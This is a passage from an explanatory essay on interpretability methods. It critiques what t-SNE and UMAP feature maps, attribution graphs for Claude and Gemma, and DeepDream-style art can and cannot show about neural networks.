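Shone and Dunlap's research in Anthropic's fellowship programme provides some independent support. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. Cammarata made a similar mistake with the Titanic neuron, which seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that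 the next word was often "boat". The examples on a dashboard can therefore make a neuron look less coherent than it is.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, a task in which false alarms and missed passages both count as errors. They chose the neurons by looking at the examples that activated each one most strongly, its automatically generated description, and its effects on the model's output. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

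## What can be read from a two-dimensional map of features?

A dashboard shows one feature at a time. To see how thousands of features relate to one another, researchers usually draw a feature map, but a two-dimensional map cannot show all of these relationships correctly. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another, while in a 1,000-dimensional space 1,001 points can. The algorithm that draws the map has to distort some distances to preserve others, so readers need to know which ones it preserved.

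### How t-SNE and UMAP place the dots

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It converts the distances between points into probabilities of being neighbours, then looks for positions on the page that give similar probabilities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably*, set out the formulas. If d_ij is the distance between points i and j in the original space, the probability that i has j as a neighbour is

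p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where the sum runs over every point k other than i. The width σ_i controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The program chooses a separate width for each point so that all points have the same effective number of neighbours. This number is the perplexity, and the user sets it. Formally, it is 2 to the power of the entropy of the point's probabilities, so a point that divides its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30.

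The program then combines the two directions into one value for each pair, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. On the map, where m_ij is the distance between two dots, it uses a different formula:

q_ij = (1 + m_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ_kl (1 + m_kl²)⁻¹

Here the sum runs over all pairs of dots. Finally, the program moves the dots to reduce the loss:

loss = Σ_ij p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

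A pair of points adds a lot to the loss if they are close neighbours in the original space but their dots are far apart on the map. If they aren't neighbours, p_ij is close to zero, so placing their dots 50 units apart instead of 10 makes little difference to the loss. The program stops when no small movement of the dots reduces the loss, and a different starting arrangement can lead to a different map.

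UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) came ten years later, from McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, which the user chooses. The strength of a link is

exp(−(d_ij − r_i) / s_i)

where r_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour and s_i is a width that the program sets for each point. UMAP doesn't make the strengths of all pairs add up to one, as t-SNE does. Its loss has a separate term that penalises dots for being close together when their points aren't neighbours. To save time, the program applies this term to only a random sample of pairs at each step. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, nevertheless treat UMAP as a neighbour-embedding method like t-SNE, since both mainly try to keep neighbours together.

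### Two datasets with one map

Suppose three features A, B and C have squared distances of 1 between A and B, 9 between A and C, and 9 between B and C. The distances are then 1, 3 and 3, so A and B are a close pair and C is well away from them. If 2σ² is 8 for A, then

p(B|A) = e^(−1/8) / (e^(−1/8) + e^(−9/8)) ≈ 0.73

Now add 100 to every squared distance, which gives 101, 109 and 109:

p(B|A) = e^(−101/8) / (e^(−101/8) + e^(−109/8)) ≈ 0.73

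The probability stays the same because every term gains the same factor, e^(−100/8), which cancels. The same perplexity therefore gives the same widths, and t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps from both datasets. But the new distances are about 10.05, 10.44 and 10.44. The ratio of the longest to the shortest has dropped from 3 to about 1.04, and the three points now form an almost equilateral triangle.

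Real points can change in this way if each one moves √50 along a new dimension of its own. Any two points then differ by √50 in two new dimensions, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove that any clustered dataset has "impostors" that are much less clustered but have the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. For A in the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. An impostor's average score can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's, so a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with hardly any separation. Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map was hard to tell from the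 original's.

These false clusters exaggerate small differences in distance. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbour as before, and the members of a cluster are slightly closer to one another than to other points. But such a slight difference may be noise. When all distances are nearly equal, changing them by 1% or less can produce a completely different map.

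Maps can also miss clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the average position of all the others, the clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, members of the same group are almost as far apart as members of different groups, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled them all together. For the extreme case of perplexity 1, they prove that one added point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of at least 0.42 impossible to distinguish from one with a score of 0.

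They chose these cases to make t-SNE fail. Earlier proofs guarantee that t-SNE shows clusters when they are round and far enough apart. Ignoring a constant in the squared distances can be useful, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Their theorems show only that a reader can't infer the strength of the clusters from the map. In their experiments UMAP had similar problems, though a single added point did less damage. UMAP also ignores a constant added to every distance, because its formula subtracts r_i, which leaves the strengths of its links unchanged.

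### What each visible property is worth

| What a reader sees | What it indicates about the original space |
| --- | --- |
| Two dots side by side | The features are probably similar, but may not be each other's nearest neighbours |
| A group of dots | Its members probably have neighbours in common, which is worth checking |
| A wide gap around a group | Very little about how distinct the group is |
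| A large or loose group | Little about how varied its members are |
| The distance between two groups | Little about how similar they are |
| No isolated dots | Little, since the map may have drawn outliers into a group |
| Top, bottom, left or right | Nothing |

The size of a group on the map carries little information because the program gives each point its own width. If one group is twice as spread out as another in the original data, the program doubles the widths there, and the two groups end up with the same neighbour probabilities. A dot's absolute position carries no information because the loss depends only on the distances between dots, which stay the same if the map is turned upside down.

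Researchers disagree about whether t-SNE is suited to finding outliers. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the tasks that suit both methods, largely because people in an earlier user study did it better with them than with alternatives. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show extreme outliers as extreme, whatever the data. In a test with 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while a simpler method mostly kept them apart. An isolated dot may well deserve a closer look, but a map without isolated dots doesn't show that the data has no outliers.

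### Why warnings failed

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis that used maps of this kind, including 75 that used t-SNE and 31 that used UMAP. Researchers generally chose suitable methods for finding neighbours and clusters, but many also used t-SNE and UMAP to compare distances, densities or how well classes separate. Neither method reliably preserves these properties. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for the choice of method. The pattern was similar in papers published after two well-known guides explained these limits in 2016 and 2019.

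The review counts using a method that doesn't suit the task as misuse, so it doesn't show how many of the papers reached false conclusions. By the same standard, the papers also misused the main alternatives about half the time.

Interviews with 12 people who use these methods suggest why the habit persists. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, and four of them did so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar method. Someone who tries ten settings and publishes the map with the clearest clusters has selected for separation, in addition to any exaggeration from the method itself.

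Jeon and colleagues also asked eight experts why years of published warnings had had so little effect. The experts thought the literature was hard for beginners. Five blamed software, because t-SNE and UMAP come in polished, well-maintained packages, while alternatives are hard to find and run. Two suspected that people prefer pictures with well-separated clusters. These are opinions from a small group, but the complaint about the literature has support elsewhere. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review whose many contributors include UMAP's first author, describes a fragmented field that has left users without clear guidance.

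### The dispute among biologists

Much of the debate about these maps comes from biology. In single-cell genomics, researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and draw each cell as a dot. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after mapping and found that, on average, fewer than half stayed the same. They also found that two methods for merging datasets mixed the cells to a similar extent in the original space, but only one result looked well mixed on a UMAP map.

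Chari and Pachter also wrote a program, Picasso, that arranges cells in any shape the user wants, including an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved the distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data, because a user has to work out both what the data contain and what the method did to them.

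Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to the choice of measures. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP is designed to preserve distances, so the researchers also tested how well a cell's type could be predicted from its neighbours on the map. The predictions were correct more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62% for the elephant. The cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have biased the comparison, but simulated data with known types gave the same result.

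Their figures also confirm part of the criticism. Fewer than four of a dot's ten nearest neighbours on the map were among the cell's ten nearest in the original space. A dot's neighbours are therefore usually the right kind of cell, but most are not among the cells most similar to it. Lause and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses, then testing them in the original data.

Irizarry (2024) takes a similar position in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* and shows how a map can mislead when it is treated as a result. He drew 100 points from a single bell-shaped distribution, which has no clusters, and UMAP split them into separate groups that changed each time he repeated the simulation. He also criticised a UMAP plot from All of Us, a large American health project, that showed racial and ethnic groups as genetically separate clusters. Using similar public data,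 he found that UMAP put most Puerto Ricans and African Americans in separate clusters, but principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variation, showed people spread continuously between European and West African ancestry.

Chari and Pachter are right that two-dimensional maps distort distances, but the maps do contain real information about groups, as Lause and colleagues argue. They still disagree about the maps' value to researchers who can check what they see against the data. Readers of a published map usually can't do this, so its value to them depends on the checks that the paper reports.

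### Published maps of features

Templeton and colleagues published interactive UMAP maps of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The researchers selected each neighbourhood by cosine similarity, which compares the features' full directions, so the claim that related features have similar directions doesn't depend on the map.

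Some of their other descriptions rely more on the layout. Around a feature for immunology, they describe groups of features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with a group for legal and social immunity "quite separated from the rest". That last group plausibly exists, but the width of the gap around it is weak evidence that the two senses of "immunity" are far apart in the model. Comparing average cosine similarities would give much better evidence.

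Feature maps may be especially prone to exaggeration. Feature directions have length one, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near 0, which puts them about 1.41 apart. A similarity of 0.2 reduces the distance by only about 11%, to 1.26. If most pairs in a dictionary have similarities in this range, its features are nearly equidistant, and t-SNE and UMAP are least stable on such data.

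Which areas of the map look crowded or empty also depends on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the largest, so the city fills more of the map even though the model is the same. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Someone who couldn't find the other boroughs on the map might wrongly conclude that the model didn't know them.

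*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) uses UMAP maps to compare features found in InceptionV1 by an ordinary sparse autoencoder with those found by a new method that takes account of how features change when an image is rotated or flipped. The new method's map has clearer clusters, which largely match families of features that earlier researchers proposed. This match supports the grouping. The claim that the new method separates families more precisely has weaker support, because UMAP maps can't show how strong clusters are. The two maps were also built from different distance measures, which could account for some of the contrast.

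*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places a UMAP map of features from Gemma 2 2B beside a graph. Each node in the graph represents one of the small overlapping balls that cover the original space, and a link joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. In one case, two features for music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but the map distorted this relationship.

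In the middle layers, the map showed two large clusters and the graph showed several smaller ones. The graph may have split up large groups, because by default the program shrinks any ball that contains more than five features. Yan and colleagues still infer from the changing shape of the maps that the model starts with broad representations, specialises in the middle layers and then integrates the results. The UMAP distortions they warn about could also affect this interpretation.

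*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 forum post by Mendel, makes a more careful argument from feature maps. It argues that if a list of separate features captured everything important about a model's activations, a map of their directions should look random, but the published maps are full of interesting structure. Clusters alone don't establish this, because Irizarry's points had clusters too. Meaningful neighbourhoods are better evidence, since UMAP places the dots without using their labels. A simple control is to shuffle the labels among the dots and ask people, without telling them which map is shuffled, whether the neighbourhoods make sense.

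### Crystals, lobes and a galaxy

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for structure among sparse-autoencoder features at three scales. They call the structures they found crystals, brain lobes and a galaxy, and describe their names for the scales as "playful analogies" that aren't meant to be precise. The evidence is much stronger for some of these structures than for others.

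A crystal is a set of features arranged in a parallelogram or trapezoid. In the best-known example, the step from "man" to "woman" should match the step from "king" to "queen". Li and colleagues calculated the differences between pairs of features and looked for repeated steps, but found mostly noise. They then switched from features to the model's activations for words with known relationships, such as countries and their capitals. These didn't form good parallelograms either, partly because the largest differences reflected the length of the words.

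The shapes became much clearer after the researchers applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups labelled in advance. The result is hard to judge because, when there are more dimensions than examples, the technique can separate even groups with random labels. A fair test would fit it on some word pairs and look for parallelograms in other pairs. The researchers found a pattern in selected word pairs after a transformation designed to bring it out, whereas the word "crystal" suggests a regular pattern that repeats throughout the material.

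The lobes have much better support. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens. They then used a program to group features that tended to be active together, without using the features' directions. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they coloured a t-SNE map by group, each colour filled its own region.

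Li and colleagues also tested the relationship in the original space, where many papers would have stopped at the coloured map. They grouped the features again, this time only by cosine similarity, and the agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. Its accuracy on features it hadn't seen was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

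Those numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because even a weak one can be many standard deviations from chance in a large sample. Both comparisons also used the trained language model, so they would need to be repeated with random weights to show that the model learned this arrangement.

Li and colleagues found that features active in the same documents tend to have similar directions. The word "lobe" also suggests a few distinct organs with separate jobs, and may add some of the persuasive power of brain images. But the researcher chooses how many groups the program returns. With three groups, the English group splits into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues ask whether any single scale is right.

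"Galaxy" describes the overall shape of the cloud of features. The features' variance falls steadily from the widest axis to the narrowest, roughly in proportion to k^(−0.47) for the kth axis in a middle layer and k^(−0.24) in the earliest. From the 1st axis to the 100th, that is about a ninefold fall in the middle layer and a threefold fall in the earliest. If the features pointed in all directions equally, their variance would be about the same along every axis. Measuring the variance doesn't require a map. The name "galaxy" adds little beyond a sense of grandeur, since nothing like gravity holds the features together.

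A related claim, that features cluster most strongly in the middle layers, is harder to accept. The paper defines its clustering measure so that higher values mean more clustering, but then cites lower values in the middle layers as evidence for this claim.

### Less distorting alternatives

Some newer methods are designed to preserve more of what t-SNE and UMAP lose. DensMAP modifies UMAP so that tightly packed groups also look tightly packed on the map. UMATO, which Jeon helped to develop, is meant to preserve distances between groups as well as neighbours. In an example from Jeon and colleagues that starts with flat data, so that the right answer is visible, both methods reproduce distances and densities better than t-SNE and UMAP do. But both are still limited to two dimensions, and Chari and Pachter found that their elephant-shaped map performed about as well as densMAP on data from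 real cells.

PCA is easier to understand because each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the original coordinates. Jeon and colleagues recommend comparing distances between groups with PCA or with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances. But two axes may show very little of how features differ. If the variance followed the middle-layer slope from *The Geometry of Concepts* exactly over 100 axes, the first two would hold only about 8% of it, and features that differ along the other 98 could overlap on the map.

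Researchers can also keep a familiar map and mark its errors. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package that shows users where a map has stretched or squeezed the data. For a claim about a few named groups, a small table of average cosine similarities is enough. Such a table could show whether features for vaccines are more similar to those for flu than to those for legal immunity.

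## How much of a computation does a circuit diagram show?

A feature map can show that two features are similar, but not whether one affects the other. Researchers draw attribution graphs to show such effects for a single prompt. Anthropic published its version of the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations later published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

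Lindsey and colleagues begin with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The published diagram has boxes with names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and its arrows show the two-step route.

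### From a prompt to a few boxes

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The researchers replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict each MLP layer's output, and each of its features can contribute to the outputs of several layers. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, so even the short Dallas prompt has a couple of thousand active features.

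This substitute is only roughly accurate. For a small research model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and correct the substitute's remaining errors by adding "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but this isn't evidence that it works the same way, because the researchers forced the outputs to match.

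Next they calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one:

influence = a × w

Here a is the first feature's activation on this prompt, and w is the strength of its connection to the second feature. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 6 to that feature's input. If another feature contributes 3 and an error node contributes 1, the total input is 10.

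The result can have millions of arrows, so a program prunes it. The program converts each influence into a share of the total input to its target, ignoring its sign. The Texas feature's share of the input to "say Austin" is 0.6. The program then multiplies the shares along each route to the answer. If Dallas supplies half of the Texas feature's input and "say Austin" supplies half of the answer's, the route from Dallas to the answer has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. A node's influence is the total strength of its routes to the answer.

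By default the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of all influence, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. Ameisen and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary and say they chose it to keep graphs manageable. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. On one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. A more lenient threshold left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

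Researchers then group the remaining features by hand and name the groups. They may group features by one shared property that matters for the prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. A group for Michael Jordan in another graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Finally, the researchers draw the groups they find interesting and leave out those with an obvious role, such as features in a sum that represent only that the prompt is about mathematics. They deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour this last drawing explains.

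Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give such figures for a Dallas graph from Gemma 2 2B. They compare their program's groups with a human annotator's groups on Neuronpedia.

| Version of the Dallas graph | Features | Named groups | Influence from prompt to answer that passes through the groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruned, not yet grouped | 1,182 | None | – |
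| Grouped by the program | 458 | 8 | 53% |
| Grouped by a person | 21 | 5 | 30% |

So about 70% of the influence in the graph takes routes that the human diagram doesn't show.

### What the graphs miss

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They think even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A successful graph can still establish that a mechanism exists in at least one context, and they claim no more than that.

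Many of the failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter beside 1945, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues consider their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

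Error nodes can also hide important parts of a computation. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

The graphs also show only active features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer because a familiar name suppressed these features, the graph won't include them unless a researcher already suspects their role and adds them. As with Feynman diagrams, newcomers can't judge how much the missing parts matter.

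### Testing a diagram by changing the model

An attribution graph describes the substitute, so researchers have to test the graph on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features barely changed and the model named the capitals of other states. They then restored the Dallas features and suppressed the Texas features. When they also activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

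This is good evidence that the model uses something like a representation of the state to choose the capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain why it answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the boxes to fit the results.

Some successful predictions are only weak evidence for a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their procedure nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next. Effects further along the route, and especially on the answer, are more informative. The researchers also had some freedom in how they intervened. Setting features to zero often changed the answer too little, so they used negative values instead. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Interventions chosen this way can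 show that a route exists, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

The Dallas graph for Claude also has direct connections from Dallas features to "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses this shortcut alongside the two-step route. Suppose "Austin" normally gets 6 units of support through Texas and 4 through the shortcut. A strong enough swap from Texas to California would produce "Sacramento", but it would also do so if Texas supplied 1 unit and the shortcut 9. The swap is therefore evidence that the model uses the route through Texas, but it doesn't show that this is the only route or even the main one, which is a practical case of non-identifiability.

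Birardi and Paulo gave Gemma prompts about cities in the other 49 states and tried to make it answer "Austin" by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying groups of features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states using the program's groups, which meant amplifying about 97 features at a time, and for 38 using the human annotator's, which meant amplifying 4. Diagrams that differ this much can pass about equally often, so the test can't show which is more complete.

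The names did matter. Amplifying the 100 most influential features regardless of their group worked for only 6 states, and shuffling the names of the human groups left no successes. But the test was easy to pass, because Birardi and Paulo counted a state as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked. Across all pairs of states, trying several combinations in this way raised the success rate of the program's groups from 31% to 73%. Random features given a similar search succeeded less than 1% of the time.

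Checking only whether the right answer disappears is a much weaker test. At the default strength, random features removed the original capital in 83% of attempts, compared with 93% for the named groups. On prompts about books, products and paintings, the random features removed the original answer more often than the named groups did.

### Do annotators agree on the groups?

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so several teams have tried to automate it. Birardi and Paulo's program tests each feature on a few related prompts and labels it using fixed rules. In the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. On the other prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the program names it "Say (capital)".

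In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. They compared the model's groups with human groups on 15 graphs from Gemma. In the main test, a language model had to pick which of ten features belonged to a group with a given description. It was right 67% of the time for human groups, 81% for machine groups of similar size and 22% for random groups.

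Those scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether a person and a machine would put the same features in it. They also don't test the human annotators' names, because a language model wrote new descriptions for all the groups. The two sets of diagrams agree on some important steps. For instance, both have a basketball group between "Michael Jordan" and the answer. But on a prompt about the season after spring, the human annotator named a group for seasons in general, while the machine named one "say summer". Only the machine's name implies that the model has already reached an answer.

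For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the machine found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, so they contributed to the answer and didn't just have plausible names. The task was fairly easy, though, because the machine was given both the prompt and the model's likely answers, and anyone who sees "Dallas" and "Austin" knows to look for Texas. Human annotators have the same advantage, so they and the machine may agree partly because both expect the same intermediate step.

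The group names revealed less about arithmetic. Earlier research found that language models add numbers by working out the last digit and the approximate total along separate routes. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for about 200 additions, and only 12 of the 1,885 group names referred to any such mechanism, while most named a digit or symbol. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the ten-feature test. A group can evidently be coherent and easy to recognise but show almost nothing about how the model gets its answer.

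People make mistakes with arithmetic features as well. Ameisen and colleagues labeled theirs based on ordinary text, then checked the labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found numerous errors. They had labeled one feature as representing totals that end in 5, when it was actually for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Most subjects don't allow such an exhaustive check. In Latent Space's interview *The Utility of Interpretability*, Ameisen said that even the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned out to be more about awe at the bridge's beauty.

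### Completeness, direction and separate parts

A tidy diagram looks complete, but the method gives no reason to think it is. The diagram also suggests that the computation flows in one direction, which is largely correct. While a model computes one token, each layer can affect only later layers, and each token can affect only itself and later tokens.

But a single arrow between two concepts can oversimplify how they interact. Ameisen and colleagues made two graphs for a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen. In the version with a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer version is shorter and easier to read, but it omits this interaction. If the features also reinforce each other in the original model, the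 shorter graph is less faithful.

Boxes also suggest separate parts that a researcher could find again on another prompt. Some evidence supports this. When a feature appeared in the graphs of two American states, Birardi and Paulo's program gave it the same group name 77% of the time. In another 16%, the name changed sensibly, for example from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". For books, however, the program gave 40% of shared features unrelated names, though trouble matching literary names may explain some of that.

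Other evidence suggests that the boxes depend heavily on the researchers' choices. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them, so a box named "say during" would stand for different features on different prompts. Patel and colleagues also rebuilt their capital-city graphs from Gemma's neurons instead of transcoder features. For the same prompt, about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph has a box for Vermont and the neuron graph doesn't.

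## What do artistic renderings of neural networks convey?

Researchers draw attribution graphs as evidence about a model. People outside the field are more likely to see pictures made for an exhibition, a news story or a company announcement, and these vary in how much they depend on any network. Some artists compute an image from a network and frame the result. Some designers restyle real data, for instance by redrawing a feature map as glowing dots on a black background. Others draw a blue brain or a robot without using any data.

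A viewer often can't tell by looking whether a picture was computed from a network or invented, since an illustrator can easily draw a convincing web of glowing dots. A better test is to ask which visible properties would change if the network changed. Suppose someone retrains an image classifier on buildings instead of animals. In an image computed from the network, towers might replace dog faces. In a restyled map of the network, the dots would move, but the glow and the black background would stay. An illustration of a blue brain would look the same. The viewer has to apply this test to one property at a time and needs to know how the maker produced the picture.

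### DeepDream

DeepDream, the best-known art computed from neural networks, began as a way to study them. Miller's *DeepDream* describes how the Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev wrote the code one night in May 2015. Mordvintsev started from a photograph instead of random noise, chose a layer in the middle of a classifier and had the program adjust the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected. If the network detected a slight resemblance to a bird in a cloud, each step made the cloud more birdlike, which strengthened the response further. A photograph of a cat became a "nightmare beast" with extra eyes on its head and haunches. It also had many doglike features, because the classifier had learned from a dataset with 118 dog breeds.

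Google announced the method in June 2015 in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which presented such images as a way to check what a network has learned. When the researchers generated images of dumbbells from noise, a muscular arm was always attached, and they suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without one. Anyone could test that claim by showing the network photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

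By the test above, the animals in a DeepDream picture are informative about the network and its training data. The composition comes mostly from the photograph, and the person running the program decides much of the rest. Choosing an early layer produces strokes and ornament, while choosing a later one produces whole objects. In *Deepdream prototypes*, Kogan (2015) found chalice-like bowls by switching layers and made animations by repeatedly zooming into the output.

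The pictures soon became famous as art. Gizmodo's *This Google Dream Bot-Inspired Artwork Is Mind Blowing* called them "the dreams of an AI", and Scientific American's *Neural Networks for Artists* called the technique the "poster child" for neural networks. In February 2016 Google and the Gray Area Foundation, a San Francisco arts organisation, exhibited and auctioned 29 works. Brueck (2016), who reported on the sale for Fortune, asked why Google's bots could make art if art is what makes us human. According to Artnet News, one of the organisers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, told a reporter that he used to think art was unique to humans but now expected aliens to have something like it.

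*Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks* (Spratt, 2018) blames the press for wrongly explaining Mordvintsev and colleagues' images as computer hallucinations, and argues that the images' unintended success as art drew attention away from the research. Spratt also criticises computer scientists for choosing such metaphors. The press was only partly to blame, because Mordvintsev and colleagues had themselves labelled some images neural net "dreams" (their quotation marks) and had ended their announcement by wondering whether networks could become a tool for artists.

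The exhibition's organisers tried to explain the technology in a brochure, which Gray Area says introduced four techniques and gave each a symbol that visitors could find beside the works. But nobody seems to have measured what visitors learned, so the evidence for what audiences thought DeepDream showed comes almost entirely from journalists and critics.

Miller's description of the nightmare beast as a vision of the world "through the eyes of the machine" is misleading, because a classifier given the original photograph would normally just identify a cat. The extra eyes appear only after a program has amplified weak responses many times. Like other optimised images, the picture is weak evidence of how the network ordinarily processes a photograph.

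Art computed from a network also doesn't have to be about the network. The most expensive work at the auction, at $8,000, was Memo Akten's *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), which started from a satellite view of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency. Akten presented it as a work about surveillance and made no claim about what any neuron detects.

### "Atlas of Perception" and the Hubble pictures

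The more recent *Atlas of Perception* (2025) explicitly draws on research, using "artistic interpretation and mechanistic interpretability techniques" to show visual concepts from inside neural networks on a circular canvas with no beginning or end. Its description raises the question of whether a few hundred elements might make up everything we see, and suggests thinking of perception as a constellation of concepts instead of a hierarchy.

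The individual images presumably depend on the network, but the circle would stay the same whatever the network had learned. The circle is therefore not evidence against a hierarchy, and image classifiers do process an image through a sequence of layers. The number of elements may also depend on a choice, such as how large to make a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

Astronomers have long combined real data with artistic choices. Elizabeth Kessler's *Picturing the Cosmos* (2012) examines how they made the colour pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Hubble's cameras record only brightness, through one filter at a time. For the Pillars of Creation, a 1995 picture of columns of gas in the Eagle Nebula, astronomers showed light from sulphur as red, from hydrogen as green and from oxygen as blue. They also chose the contrast and orientation. Kessler argues that such pictures resemble nineteenth-century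 paintings of the American West by artists such as Thomas Moran and Albert Bierstadt, with towering forms and dramatic light that make the viewer feel small.

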